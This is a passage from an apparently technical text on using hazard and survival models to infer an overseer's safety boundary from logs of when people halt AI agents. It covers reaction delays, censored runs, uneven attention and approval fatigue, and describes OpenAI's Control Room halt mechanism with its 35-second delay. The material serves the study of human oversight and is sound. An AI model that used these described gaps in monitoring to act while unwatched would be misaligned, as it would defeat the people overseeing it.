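A binary classifier treats all stops as the same event unless the analyst separates them. Piller and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. The analyst can make a copy of the rows for each reason and label as 1 only the stops made for that reason. In the copy for safety, a run that the overseer halted because it was slow has only 0s, and it leaves the risk set after its last row. Any binary classifier can then estimate the cause-specific hazard, the hazard of a stop for that one reason. The alternative is a single model with several outcomes:

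h_k = exp(η_k) / (1 + exp(η_1) + exp(η_2) + …)

Here η_k is the weighted sum of features for reason k, and the 1 in the denominator represents the outcome of no stop. This model needs no copies, but it cannot be fitted with binary classifiers.

The marshmallow study shows why the separate hazards are useful. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the agents' stated reasons for giving in and found that impulse accounted for 42.6% of the early endings but only 16.0% of the late ones. This share could have fallen because agents gave in on impulse less often, or because they gave in for other reasons, such as fatigue, more often. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a separate hazard for each reason.

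### The logit and the complementary log-log

A weighted sum of features can be any number, whereas a hazard has to lie between 0 and 1. The link function connects them. Logistic regression uses the logit:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β × x

Raising x by one unit multiplies the odds of a stop by exp(β). The main alternative is the complementary log-log:

log(−log(1 − h)) = α_t + β × x

The quantity −log(1 − h) is the rate of stopping, added up over the step. If an overseer can press the button at any instant, and her rate of pressing adds up to r over the step, the probability that she does not press it is exp(−r), so h = 1 − exp(−r) and r = −log(1 − h). With this link, raising x by one unit multiplies the rate by exp(β).

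The two links nearly agree when stops are rare and diverge when they are common:

| Hazard | After doubling the odds | After doubling the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

This is why the choice often matters little in medicine, where the chance of an event in any one interval is usually small. *Logistic regression in survival analysis* (1985) found that logistic regression on grouped event times often gives estimates close to those of a model that multiplies rates. When an agent is obviously dangerous, the hazard of the overseer halting it may be 0.4 or more, and the links then differ noticeably.

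Poletti and colleagues' formula for an overseer who expects danger is a complementary log-log model. It can be rearranged in three steps:

h = 1 − exp(−a × C)

−log(1 − h) = a × C

log(−log(1 − h)) = log a + log C

Here a is the overseer's worriedness and C is the expected future cost. The constant term is log a, and the coefficient of log C is exactly 1. An analyst who already has an estimate of C can therefore test the formula by letting the software estimate that coefficient. A value well below 1 would mean that the overseer responds less than proportionally to danger, or that the estimate of C is poor.

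The analyst usually wants to find the expected cost C, and ordinary regression software is not enough for this because C depends on the unknown costs of many future states. The data also cannot determine the scale of the costs, since doubling them all and halving a leaves every hazard unchanged. If the expected cost in a state is 0, the hazard is 0 too, so a single accidental stop there would have probability 0 and rule out the true costs. Adding a small constant rate b for accidents, so that −log(1 − h) = b + a × C, avoids this problem.

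Rebalancing the data by weighting the stops multiplies the odds of a stop by a constant. In a logit model, this changes only the constant term. In a complementary log-log model, it also distorts the estimated effects of the features, so it is better to keep the original weights.

### The Cox model

Researchers who measure time continuously most often use the Cox model, in which the hazard is a rate:

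h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × x(t))

The features x(t) may change during the run. Cox's method estimates β without estimating the baseline h₀(t). At the moment of each stop, the analyst looks at all the runs that were still going at that point on the clock and calculates the probability that the stop would fall on the run it did fall on:

exp(β × x of the stopped run) / sum of exp(β × x) over the risk set

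The baseline is the same for every run, so it cancels. Suppose ten runs are still going and one is in an unsafe state that multiplies its hazard by five. If a stop occurs, it falls on that run with probability 5/14, or 36%. The analyst chooses β to maximize the product of these probabilities over all stops, which requires knowing the state of every run in the risk set at each stop.

In the running example, the Cox model would not detect the boundary. All the runs at step 6 are at level 6, so each is equally likely to be the one stopped, whatever the value of β. The boundary affects only the baseline, which the method does not estimate.

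When agents act in steps, several stops can also occur at the same step. Suresh and colleagues explain that the Cox model uses the order of events, so it needs an approximation for such ties. In the running example, 400 stops occur at level 6. A discrete-time model handles these ties without adjustment. Its logit version converges to the Cox model as the intervals get shorter, so the analyst loses little by using steps.

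### Steps, seconds or miles

A hazard is always measured per unit of something, and the analyst has to choose the unit. Steps suit an agent that could do harm with any action. Seconds may be better if the overseer is watching a screen and could halt the agent at any time. For a language model, tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, measure how much output the overseer has had to follow.

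When steps differ in duration, measuring time in steps rather than seconds can make harmless features look dangerous. Suppose an impatient overseer has a stopping rate of 0.01 per second, whatever the agent does. She stops a one-second step with probability 0.01 and a one-minute step with probability 1 − exp(−0.6) = 0.45. If time is measured in steps, she seems to object strongly to actions that take a long time. With the complementary log-log link, the analyst can correct for this by adding the logarithm of the step's duration to the weighted sum, with its coefficient fixed at 1. This works because rates add up over time. Piller and colleagues describe the same term, called an offset, for continuous-time models.

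Data on self-driving cars show how much depends on the clock. California requires companies that test such cars on its roads to report disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode and the human driver takes over. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed two years of reports, from December 2017 to November 2019, by four companies. The last column of this table follows from their counts of the months in which each car was active:

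| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Thousands of miles | Per 1,000 miles | Per car per active month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | 0.14 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | 0.07 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | 0.21 |

Waymo has the lowest rate per mile and Zoox has by far the highest. Per month, Cruise has the lowest rate, at half of Waymo's, and Pony AI has the highest. The order changes because a Waymo car drove about 1,750 miles in an active month and a Zoox car only about 350. Miles are the fairer measure here, since a driver has no reason to intervene when the car is parked.

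Hong and colleagues used both clocks. In their model, the rate for car i on day t is

λ_i(t) = λ₀(t) × x_i(t)

where x_i(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles, which can change over the two years. For Waymo it fell from about 0.1 to 0.05, and for Cruise from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, though the early figure rests on two cars that drove very little. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6.

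Hong and colleagues interpret the falling rates as improvements in the technology. This is plausible, but their data did not include speed or whether a car was on a busy street or a freeway, so easier routes or more trusting drivers could have produced the same trend. We also cannot locate a boundary from these figures, because they show how often drivers took over but not in what situations. Not every disengagement was an overseer's decision, since the car's own system could start one with a warning.

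### Runs that resume

A test car can disengage many times, and a programmer who interrupts an agent often lets it continue with new instructions. Piller and colleagues handle repeated events like these by splitting the history into episodes. Each episode has an entry time, an exit time and a label for whether the event occurred, and it contributes rows only for the time between entry and exit. The agent is not at risk of being halted while it is already halted, so the pause contributes no rows.

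The analyst then has to decide whether the clock restarts after each halt. If it does, the baseline describes the time since the agent last resumed, which makes sense for an overseer who watches closely at first and then relaxes. Hong and colleagues do not restart the clock. Their rate depends on the date and the distance driven, but not on how recently the driver last took over or how often she has done so. They tested whether some cars had persistently higher rates than others from the same company and found almost no sign of it, but the test probably had little power because Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each and Cruise's only half of one.

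Ignoring earlier interventions is riskier with an agent that someone has just corrected. Suppose that in the running example the overseer stops the agent at level 6, and it resumes from level 3 and passes through levels 3 to 5 again. If she lets it continue as before, the new rows are further evidence that she accepts those levels. But the first stop may have made her wary, and she may now halt the agent at level 4. Pooling the two episodes would then make it look as if she had always had some objection to level 4. If the analyst adds the number of earlier stops as a feature, the model can estimate her hazard at level 4 separately for before and after the first stop.

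## The delay between the danger and the stop

The hazard model labels every step before a stop 0 because the overseer did not stop the agent at those steps. This reasoning fails for steps taken after she objected but before her stop took effect. The reaction delay is the time from when the agent enters the unsafe set to when it is stopped, and every step during that time looks acceptable in the record. Analysts can correct for the delay in several ways, but all of them require some information about its length.

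### Four parts of the delay

An overseer has to notice the danger, decide to stop the agent and act on that decision, and then the system has to halt. In Yue's case, the last two steps made up much of the delay.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes how people contributed to the delay when they supervised simulated cars in the paper's experiments. Sometimes a supervisor did not react in time, sometimes she saw the car slowly going wrong but waited in case it recovered, and sometimes she took control too late to prevent a crash. Small errors may also become visible only once they have accumulated, as in the progress rule of Teegavarapu and colleagues.

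The halting time depends on the software. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. A cache in this permission check causes the delay. OpenAI aims to make the halt immediate.

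An agent that takes a step every five seconds could take seven more steps during a 35-second delay. An analyst can fully correct for the time between the order to stop and the end of the output if the log records both, but the human parts of the delay have no such timestamps.

### Reaction times from driving

Studies of drivers give some idea of how long people take to react. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people. In about half, the car met a situation it could not handle and told the driver to take over. Drivers took 2.63 seconds on average to respond by pulling a trigger behind the steering wheel. Because the drivers knew roughly what to expect, the researchers multiplied this figure by 1.35, a correction from earlier work on automated cars, to estimate 3.55 seconds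 for a surprised driver.

In a Cox model fitted to the reaction times, drivers who had experienced a takeover before responded at 2.34 times the rate of those who had not at any given moment, and drivers in heavy traffic responded at 0.60 times the rate of those in light traffic. The model correctly predicted which of two drivers would respond first about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural-network version was correct 59% of the time on new data, and its estimate of the effect of traffic conflicted with the Cox model's. In both models, earlier takeover experience shortened reaction times, so this result is firmer than the one for traffic.

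The model is less informative about the slowest drivers. Ansar and Farooq coded responses that took longer than 3.55 seconds as 0, the usual code for a censored time, although they knew exactly when these drivers had responded. They also left out the attempts that ended in a crash, which an analyst of late stops would want along with the slow responses.

Older data show much shorter delays. From 2015 to 2017, California's disengagement reports also recorded how quickly test drivers took over after an alert. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites averages of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds from studies of these reports, which is between the usual braking times of motorcyclists (0.60 seconds) and car drivers (1.13 seconds). The test drivers were supervising the car as their job, whereas Ansar and Farooq gave their drivers a second task in half of the scenarios. Researchers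 expected the test drivers to react more slowly as they came to trust the cars, and experienced users of AI agents may also take longer to stop them.

Both sets of figures measure reaction time from the moment the car alerts the driver. Someone who stops an agent without an alert has to notice the problem first, and the log doesn't show when the problem began. Ansar and Farooq acknowledge that this makes reaction times less relevant for voluntary takeovers. An average of one to three seconds is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a typical delay for an overseer who responds only to present danger.

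The number of steps the agent takes during the delay also depends on its speed. In 2.63 seconds, an agent that acts once a second takes two or three steps, and one that acts ten times a second takes 26. The same overseer will therefore seem more permissive when she watches a faster agent.

### A lag of two steps

If every stop in the running example again arrives two steps late, the jump in the hazard moves from level 6 to level 8. A per-step classifier misplaces the boundary just as a hazard model does, because neither is trained on any row at level 6 or 7 labeled 1. More runs would not correct this error and would make the analyst more confident in the wrong boundary.

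The analyst might respond by labelling the step of the stop and the two steps before it as unsafe. This table gives the share of runs in which he would mark a level unsafe, out of the runs that reach it:

| Level | No lag | Lag of two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and below | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 64% | 0% |
| 6 | 78% | 40% |
| 7 | 78% | 64% |
| 8 and above | 78% | 78% |

If the lag really is two steps, he marks no safe level as unsafe. But if the overseer reacts at once, he wrongly marks level 4 as unsafe whenever she stops the agent at 6, which happens in 40% of runs, and level 5 whenever she stops it at 6 or 7, which happens in 64%. A classifier trained on these labels, with its threshold at one half, would misplace the boundary in both cases, at 5 without a lag and at 7 with one.

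If the delay is nearly constant, shifting the risk label works better than widening it. The analyst gives each row the risk level from two steps earlier and fits the hazard model as usual. The row for step 8 then gets level 6, and the hazard jumps from 0 to 0.4 at that level. If there was actually no delay, the jump appears at level 4. An error in the assumed delay therefore moves the estimated boundary by one level per step of error, but does not blur it.

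### Windows before an intervention

Robotics researchers mostly handle this delay by labeling a window of time around each intervention as bad. The best-known version is Expert Intervention Learning, by Spencer and colleagues. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as treating states as good when the person leaves the robot alone, and as bad from shortly before she takes over until shortly before she hands back control. The bad period continues after she takes over because her first corrective movements still pass through undesirable states. An overseer who stops an agent doesn't hand back control, so only the part of the window before the intervention applies.

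A short window works if people react promptly, but a longer one includes more steps to which nobody objected. Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps on people's interventions in driving simulations. Results were poor when they labelled the whole 30-step window bad, and also when they labelled every state good except the chosen bad ones. They settled on labelling states good only if they fell outside the 30-step window. This is a sensible compromise, because an analyst can leave a step unlabelled when it is unclear whether the overseer had already objected to it.

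Schwager and colleagues adjust the window to each intervention. Their system learns a driver's preferred speeds from the moments when she presses a pedal to overrule the car. It extends each intervention backwards by half its length, up to three seconds' driving. At constant speed, a four-second press would count as starting two seconds earlier, and a ten-second press three seconds earlier. The system then averages the result with the car's original speeds, because people tend to overcorrect as well as react late.

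In a simulator study with 43 drivers, people were more satisfied with the adaptive system than with the original and intervened less often. But the factor of one half came from inspecting earlier data, and the original system did not learn at all, so the backward shift may have contributed little to the improvement.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested RLIF, a method that penalises the states before an intervention, with four people supervising simulated robot arms on two tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed. This is weak evidence against penalising those states, because a method that merely stored the interventions as extra training data also failed.

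### A distribution of delays

Human delays vary, so a single lag or window can only be right on average. The alternative is to give each possible delay a probability. If E is the step at which the agent enters the unsafe set and d(k) is the probability of a delay of k steps, then

P(T = t) = Σ P(E = e) × d(t − e)

where the sum runs over all entry steps e up to t. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution. It spreads the stops that belong to each entry step over the steps that follow.

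When the log records the states the agent went through, each candidate boundary fixes the entry step in every run, and the sum reduces to one term, d(t − e). Suppose the delay is one step with probability 0.5, two with 0.3 and three with 0.2, and the overseer stops three runs of the running example at levels 7, 8 and 9. With the boundary at 6, the delays were one, two and three steps, and the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. A boundary at 7 or higher would require a delay of less than one step in the first run, and a boundary at 5 or lower would require a delay of at least four steps in the last, so every boundary other than 6 has likelihood 0.

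Stop times alone cannot separate a late reaction from a late entry into danger, so the analyst has to get the delay d from another source. If he assumed that every delay was one step longer, a boundary at 5 would fit equally well. He could stage runs in which he plants a danger at a known step and times the overseer's response. But the overseer will probably react faster to an obvious planted danger than to a borderline case, and borderline cases determine where the boundary lies.

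### One label for the whole run

An analyst can also discard the exact time of the stop and keep only the fact that something in the run was unsafe. A late stop still labels the run correctly, as long as it comes before the run ends. But it is then difficult to work out which step was unsafe.

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) show how to spread such labels over the states. An evaluator labels a segment of a run unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The probability that a segment is safe is therefore the product of the probabilities that its states are safe:

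P(segment safe) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(k)

For a long segment this product is close to 0, which makes training unstable. They therefore replace the probability that at least one state is unsafe, 1 − p(1) × … × p(k), with the probability that all of them are, (1 − p(1)) × … × (1 − p(k)). In effect, every state inherits the label of its segment, and the best estimate for a state becomes

p = g / (g + b)

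where g is how often the state occurs in safe segments and b how often it occurs in unsafe ones. The method classifies a state as unsafe if p is below one half.

The method can mistake a safe state for an unsafe one, but it never misses an unsafe state, because an unsafe state never occurs in a segment that the evaluator correctly labelled safe. The mistake can happen when a safe state occurs only in stopped runs. Suppose we have 1,000 runs of the running example, all of which end in a stop, and add 1,500 runs that finish at level 3 and that the evaluator labelled safe. Levels 0 to 3 then have p = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6 and count as safe. Levels 4 and 5 are also safe, but they occur only in stopped runs, so the method calls them unsafe and puts the boundary at 4. If the additional runs had continued to level 5, the method would have correctly put the boundary at 6.

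Because the error is one-sided, a policy that is safe by the estimated costs is also safe by the true ones, provided the data cover every state. This guarantee assumes that the overseer misses nothing. If she overlooks a danger, or if the run finishes before her stop takes effect, unsafe states end up in a run labelled safe, and the estimated costs can be too low as well as too high. The experiments did not test this, because a script with access to the true costs supplied the labels.

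Even with perfect labels, the method cannot always use whole runs. In the driving simulations, an untrained agent behaved so badly that nearly every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving almost no safe segments for comparison. The researchers had to label single states there, and also in tasks with small obstacles, which the agent touches only briefly. One task that did use whole runs has a simulated car circle within limits. The trained agent broke those limits only 0.54% of the time but earned a return of 9.4, against 14.3 for the best agent trained with the true costs. Loosening the limit on estimated cost improved its performance, as one would expect if the estimates were too cautious.

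### Learning from Delayed Interventions

The method of Zhu and colleagues, called Learning from Delayed Interventions, keeps the timing of each intervention and adds a rough measure of how late it was. Their overseer privately assigns a cost to each action. She takes over at step t when the costs of the last w steps, up to and including step t, add up to more than a threshold α:

c(t − w) + … + c(t) > α

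An attentive overseer has a lower threshold α than a distracted one. In the running example, suppose each step at level 6 or above has a cost of 1. With α = 0.5 she intervenes at level 6, and with α = 2.5 she intervenes at level 8, when the total cost reaches 3. The higher threshold therefore produces the two-step lag. If a single error has a cost above α, she intervenes immediately, so the delay, unlike a fixed lag, shrinks as the danger grows.

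The method estimates costs by comparing pairs of segments. A segment that ended in an intervention had a total cost above the threshold at the time, and any other segment had a total at or below it. An interrupted segment therefore had a higher total than an uninterrupted one if its threshold was at least as high. For example, a segment interrupted at threshold 3 ranks above an uninterrupted segment at threshold 1, because the first total is above 3 and the second is at most 1. If the interrupted segment's threshold was 1 and the other's was 3, either total could be larger, so the method does not compare them.

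The method then looks for costs that reproduce these rankings. Writing C for the sum of the estimated costs over a segment, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(segment i cost more than segment j) = exp(C_i) / (exp(C_i) + exp(C_j))

A step that occurs equally often in both kinds of segment does little to explain the rankings, so its estimated cost can stay low even if it often comes shortly before an intervention. Labeling every step in a window as bad cannot separate such steps from the ones that do explain the rankings.

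Comparisons alone do not fix the costs, however. All segments have the same length, so adding 10 to the cost of every step would leave each ranking unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second loss. They take actions that the expert performed, add random noise ε, and train the model to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise:

(c(s, expert's action + ε) − |ε|)²

This keeps the cost of the expert's own action near 0 and assigns higher costs to actions that differ more from it. Finally, they train the driving policy to imitate the expert where she was in control and to keep the estimated cost low everywhere.

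They tested the method with human experts on three tasks in a two-dimensional traffic simulator: driving along a four-lane highway, passing through a roundabout, and making a left turn at a junction. They also used Humanoid, a simulated walking robot that is too complex for a person to control, so a trained policy acted as the expert and a formula decided when it intervened. The baselines were:

- HG-DAgger, which only imitates the expert's actions;
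- Expert Intervention Learning, with the windows described above;
- the noisy-action loss without the comparisons;
- the noisy-action loss combined with direct judgements about which of two segments was worse.

For the driving tasks, the table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, off the road, or on the wrong side of the road. For Humanoid, it gives the reward, where higher is better.

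| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Junction | Humanoid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 34% | 24% | 40% | 3,863 |
| Direct judgements | 83% | 32% | 46% | 3,739 |
| Noisy-action loss only | 84% | 40% | 45% | 3,587 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% | 3,344 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% | 2,433 |

The gain on the highway is large, and the car also travelled nearly twice as far as with the next best method. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is partly because the highway task had the most interventions, more than 2,200. The lead at the junction and on Humanoid is small, about one standard deviation or less. Expert Intervention Learning did worst on the highway, where it drove fastest and always crashed or left the road. Zhu and colleagues say this is because it treats states without an intervention as good, which is too optimistic when interventions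 come late.

Both losses were necessary. Without the noisy-action loss, 99% of highway runs ended badly, and without the comparison loss, 84% did. Adding runs that nobody supervised also helped, and without them 50% ended badly.

In a further experiment on Humanoid, Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay by training HG-DAgger on equally large sets of interventions with low, average and high delay. It earned rewards of 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343 respectively. Their own method, trained on high-delay data, earned 3,863, recovering about three fifths of the reward lost to delay. HG-DAgger, which simply imitates the expert, still did better when the expert intervened promptly.

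### The overseer's report of her own delay

The comparisons need a threshold for every intervention, and in the driving tasks this came from the expert. After each intervention, she chose one of four levels:

| Level | Situation when she intervened |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a small deviation |
| 2 | A serious mistake that would lead to a crash within 10 steps, or a marked slowdown or missed opportunity |
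| 3 | A critical state in which only immediate action could save the run |
| 4 | A crash had already happened, or she could not prevent one |

These levels describe how bad things had become, which is easier to judge than how many seconds had passed. Zhu and colleagues point out that people could assign them after all the runs are over. But someone who reports a level 3 already tells the analyst a good deal about where the danger lies, which the analyst hoped to infer from the timing. Level 2 also mixes danger with slowness, so the estimated costs will not reflect safety alone.

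Zhu and colleagues tested how much their results depend on these reports. During data collection, they had given the expert a target threshold, which they raised as the policy improved. When they used this target in place of her own report, the share of highway runs that ended badly rose from 34% to 58%. The best baseline's share was 83%, so about half of the method's advantage disappeared. The other half did not depend on her report, but it still depended on some information about delay, because the targets had guided her behaviour and followed the same upward trend as her reports. They did not test using the same threshold for every intervention, as an analyst with only a log of stops would have to do.

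They assume that overseers generally know in hindsight how late they stopped the agent. This seems reasonable for an overseer who saw the mistake and waited, since she can remember waiting. An overseer who was looking elsewhere can report that the car was about to crash when she looked back, but she may not know when it first went wrong unless she watches a recording.

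## Runs that end without a stop

A late stop makes a few unsafe steps look acceptable, and a run that ends without a stop can make all of its unsafe steps look acceptable. Several methods for training robots still treat the lack of an intervention as approval. Expert Intervention Learning is one, and Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that two others, IWR and Sirius, use the robot's own actions as training examples wherever nobody intervenes.

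How much an analyst can learn from an unstopped step depends on how likely the overseer would have been to stop it if it were unsafe. Suppose the analyst thinks level 6 is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and the overseer stops the unsafe steps she watches with probability 0.4 and never stops safe ones. If she watches every step, one unstopped step at level 6 lowers the probability that the level is unsafe from 50% to 38%, and ten lower it to less than 1%. If each step has only a one-in-ten chance of being watched, ten unstopped steps lower it only to 40%.

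### Four ways to miss a stop

A stop can be missing from the data for four main reasons:

- The run reaches a fixed budget of steps, time or tokens before the overseer acts.
- The overseer looks away.
- Recording starts after the run has begun, so runs that she stopped earlier never enter the file. Statisticians call this left truncation.
- Someone ends the run by other means because it is becoming risky. An automatic filter might block it, for example, or a colleague might close the program.

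Standard estimators require that runs that drop out resemble those that continue, after adjusting for measured differences. This assumption is called independent censoring. *MENSA* (Lillelund, Foomani and colleagues, 2024) expresses it as the independence of T, the time of the stop, and C, the time at which observation ends, given the features X. Newer methods often require it too, including the neural network of Monod and colleagues.

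| Reason for the missing stop | Treatment | Is the assumption broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Remove the run from later risk sets | No |
| Overseer looked away | Count only the steps she watched | Only if her attention followed signs missing from the log |
| Late recording | Add the run to the risk set when recording starts | Only if someone began recording because the run looked bad |
| Run cut short as risky | Use weights or bounds | Yes, unless the log contains the signs that led to the cut |

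A budget is harmless if nobody adjusts it in response to the run. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this test to language-model agents on four benchmarks, with limits from 7 to 50 steps. It treats runs that reach the limit as censored, but not runs that end because the agent produced output the software could not execute, since such failures suggest the agent was struggling.

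Runs that exhaust their budget can still differ from other runs. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get research software working, agents running on five models failed in 63% of the runs they ended themselves and in 84% of those that hit a time or step limit. A fixed step limit still doesn't break the assumption, because every run that reaches it ends there. But discarding these runs leaves the analyst with an easier set of tasks. A time limit needs more care if the analyst measures time in steps. Slow runs then hit the limit after fewer steps, and an agent may be slow because it is in trouble.

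### The wrong denominator

Suppose users set budgets of different sizes before their runs begin. Of 100 runs that reach level 6, the overseer stops 40 there. Another 30 run out of budget, and the remaining 30 go on to level 7, where she stops 12. The hazard is 40/100 = 0.4 at level 6 and 12/30 = 0.4 at level 7.

An analyst who counts the 30 expired runs as having passed level 7 safely gets a hazard of 12/60 = 0.2. Programmers can easily make this mistake when they pad all runs to the same length with rows labelled 0. The error also grows with each level. Only 18 runs reach level 8, where we would expect about 7 stops, but the padded data contain 48 runs at that level, so the hazard appears to be 0.15. The overseer seems to grow more tolerant as the danger increases, although she is equally strict at all three levels.

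Deleting the expired runs is wrong too. They passed level 6 without a stop, so they belong in its risk set. Deleting them would make the hazard at that level 40/70 = 0.57. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measure this error in a simulation where about 31% of the observations are censored. The true median time is 25, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 25.09, but deleting the censored cases gives 22.06.

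### Attention as exposure

An overseer can only stop what she notices. If she watches a share w of the steps at some level, and stops a step she is watching with probability h, the hazard in the data is w × h. Suppose that she watches 10% of steps at level 6, 50% at level 7 and 90% at level 8, and that h is 0.4 at all three. For 1,000 steps at each level, the expected numbers are:

| Level | Steps watched | Stops | Stops per step | Stops per watched step |
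|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 500 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 900 | 360 | 0.36 | 0.4 |

Without a record of which steps the overseer watched, the boundary appears to lie at level 8, and the few stops at level 6 look like accidents. More runs would not help, because the data determine only the product w × h. With such a record, the analyst can exclude the unwatched steps and recover 0.4 at every level. The estimate for level 6 is less precise, with a standard error of 0.05 against 0.016 at level 8, because she watched only 100 steps at level 6.

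People seem to monitor agents unevenly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions and oversight. Of these, 70.1% said they paid closer attention when the work was important or risky, 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring, and 31.8% watched less after several reliable runs. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. If people watch where they expect danger, they will rarely stop an action that nobody thinks of as dangerous, even if it would horrify anyone who saw it.

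Overseers' attention can also depend on how long a run has lasted. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored agents in real time, and some noticed trouble only from cues such as an unusually long run. If their stops cluster late in long runs, an analyst cannot tell whether the danger arose late or had gone unnoticed earlier.

Approval prompts don't fully solve the problem, even though they require an answer. In the same survey of practitioners, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines and should not by themselves count as a preference.

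A log of where someone looked also doesn't show how carefully she looked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The rate of gaze fixations was not a reliable sign of scrutiny, because it was lower in successful tasks overall but higher when the researchers compared each person's successes with her own failures. Time was more informative. People spent longer on successful tasks, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8 for the others, and typed for a smaller share of that longer time.

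These participants were reviewing code, not halting an agent as it worked, but the result suggests that a record of an open window or a steady gaze will overstate an overseer's attention. Dividing by watched steps will then correct only part of the bias. The planted dangers that help measure her reaction delay can also test her attention more directly, if the analyst counts how many she catches. He should spread them over the whole session, since vigilance can fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

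### Recordings that start late

Suppose the log begins at level 7. Of 100 runs that reach level 6, the overseer stops 40 before recording starts, and the other 60 are logged. An analyst who assumes the log covers these runs from the beginning will count 60 runs at level 6 with no stops and put the boundary at 7, even though he has no evidence about level 6.

The same mistake once made winning an Academy Award appear to lengthen actors' lives. As Alligon and colleagues recount, researchers found that winners lived almost four years longer than less successful performers. But an actor has to live long enough to win, and a later analysis that allowed for this found no significant difference.

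To correct for late recording, the analyst adds each run to the risk set only at the step where its recording starts. Suppose another 100 runs were recorded from the beginning, with 40 stops at level 6. Combining the two files without the correction gives a hazard of 40/160 = 0.25 at that level. The correct risk set contains only the 100 fully recorded runs, so the hazard is 0.4.

*Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* shows in simulations that this correction removes the bias when, among people with the same features, time of entry is unrelated to survival. With agents, that condition fails if a user turns on logging because a run already looks strange. Strange runs are then over-represented in the logs, and the overseer will seem stricter than she is.

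### Weights for runs cut short

Suppose instead that none of the 60 runs that pass level 6 runs out of budget. In 30 of them the agent is about to delete files, and in the other 30 it is about to move them. Without a filter, the overseer would stop 70% of the deletions and 10% of the moves, which makes 21 + 3 = 24 stops and a hazard of 24/60 = 0.4 at level 7. But an automatic filter ends 20 of the deletion runs before she can act. She stops 7 of the 10 remaining deletion runs and 3 of the 30 moves. The hazard now appears to be 10/40 = 0.25, because the filter has removed 20 of the runs she was most likely to stop.

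Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights correct this by letting the remaining runs stand in for the missing ones. A deletion run had a 1 in 3 chance of getting past the filter, so each of the 10 survivors counts three times. The moves all got through and count once:

(7 × 3 + 3 × 1) / (10 × 3 + 30 × 1) = 24/60 = 0.4

Over several steps, the chances multiply. If p(k) is the probability that a run remains under observation at step k, given that it was still under observation before, its weight at step t is

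w(t) = 1 / [p(1) × p(2) × … × p(t)]

The analyst can estimate these probabilities with a second logistic regression. It uses the same kind of rows as the hazard model, but a row is labelled 1 if something other than a stop ended the observation there. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes this procedure for clinical trials.

An analyst who adds the type of action to the hazard model gets 0.7 for deletions and 0.1 for moves without any weights. He needs weights if he wants the hazard for all runs at level 7 together. The weights work only if the log contains what the filter responded to. If it doesn't distinguish deletions from moves, all 40 remaining runs get the same weight and the estimate stays at 0.25. The weights also become unstable when few runs get through the filter. If only one deletion run had got through, it would count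 30 times, and if none had, no weighting could make up for the missing runs.

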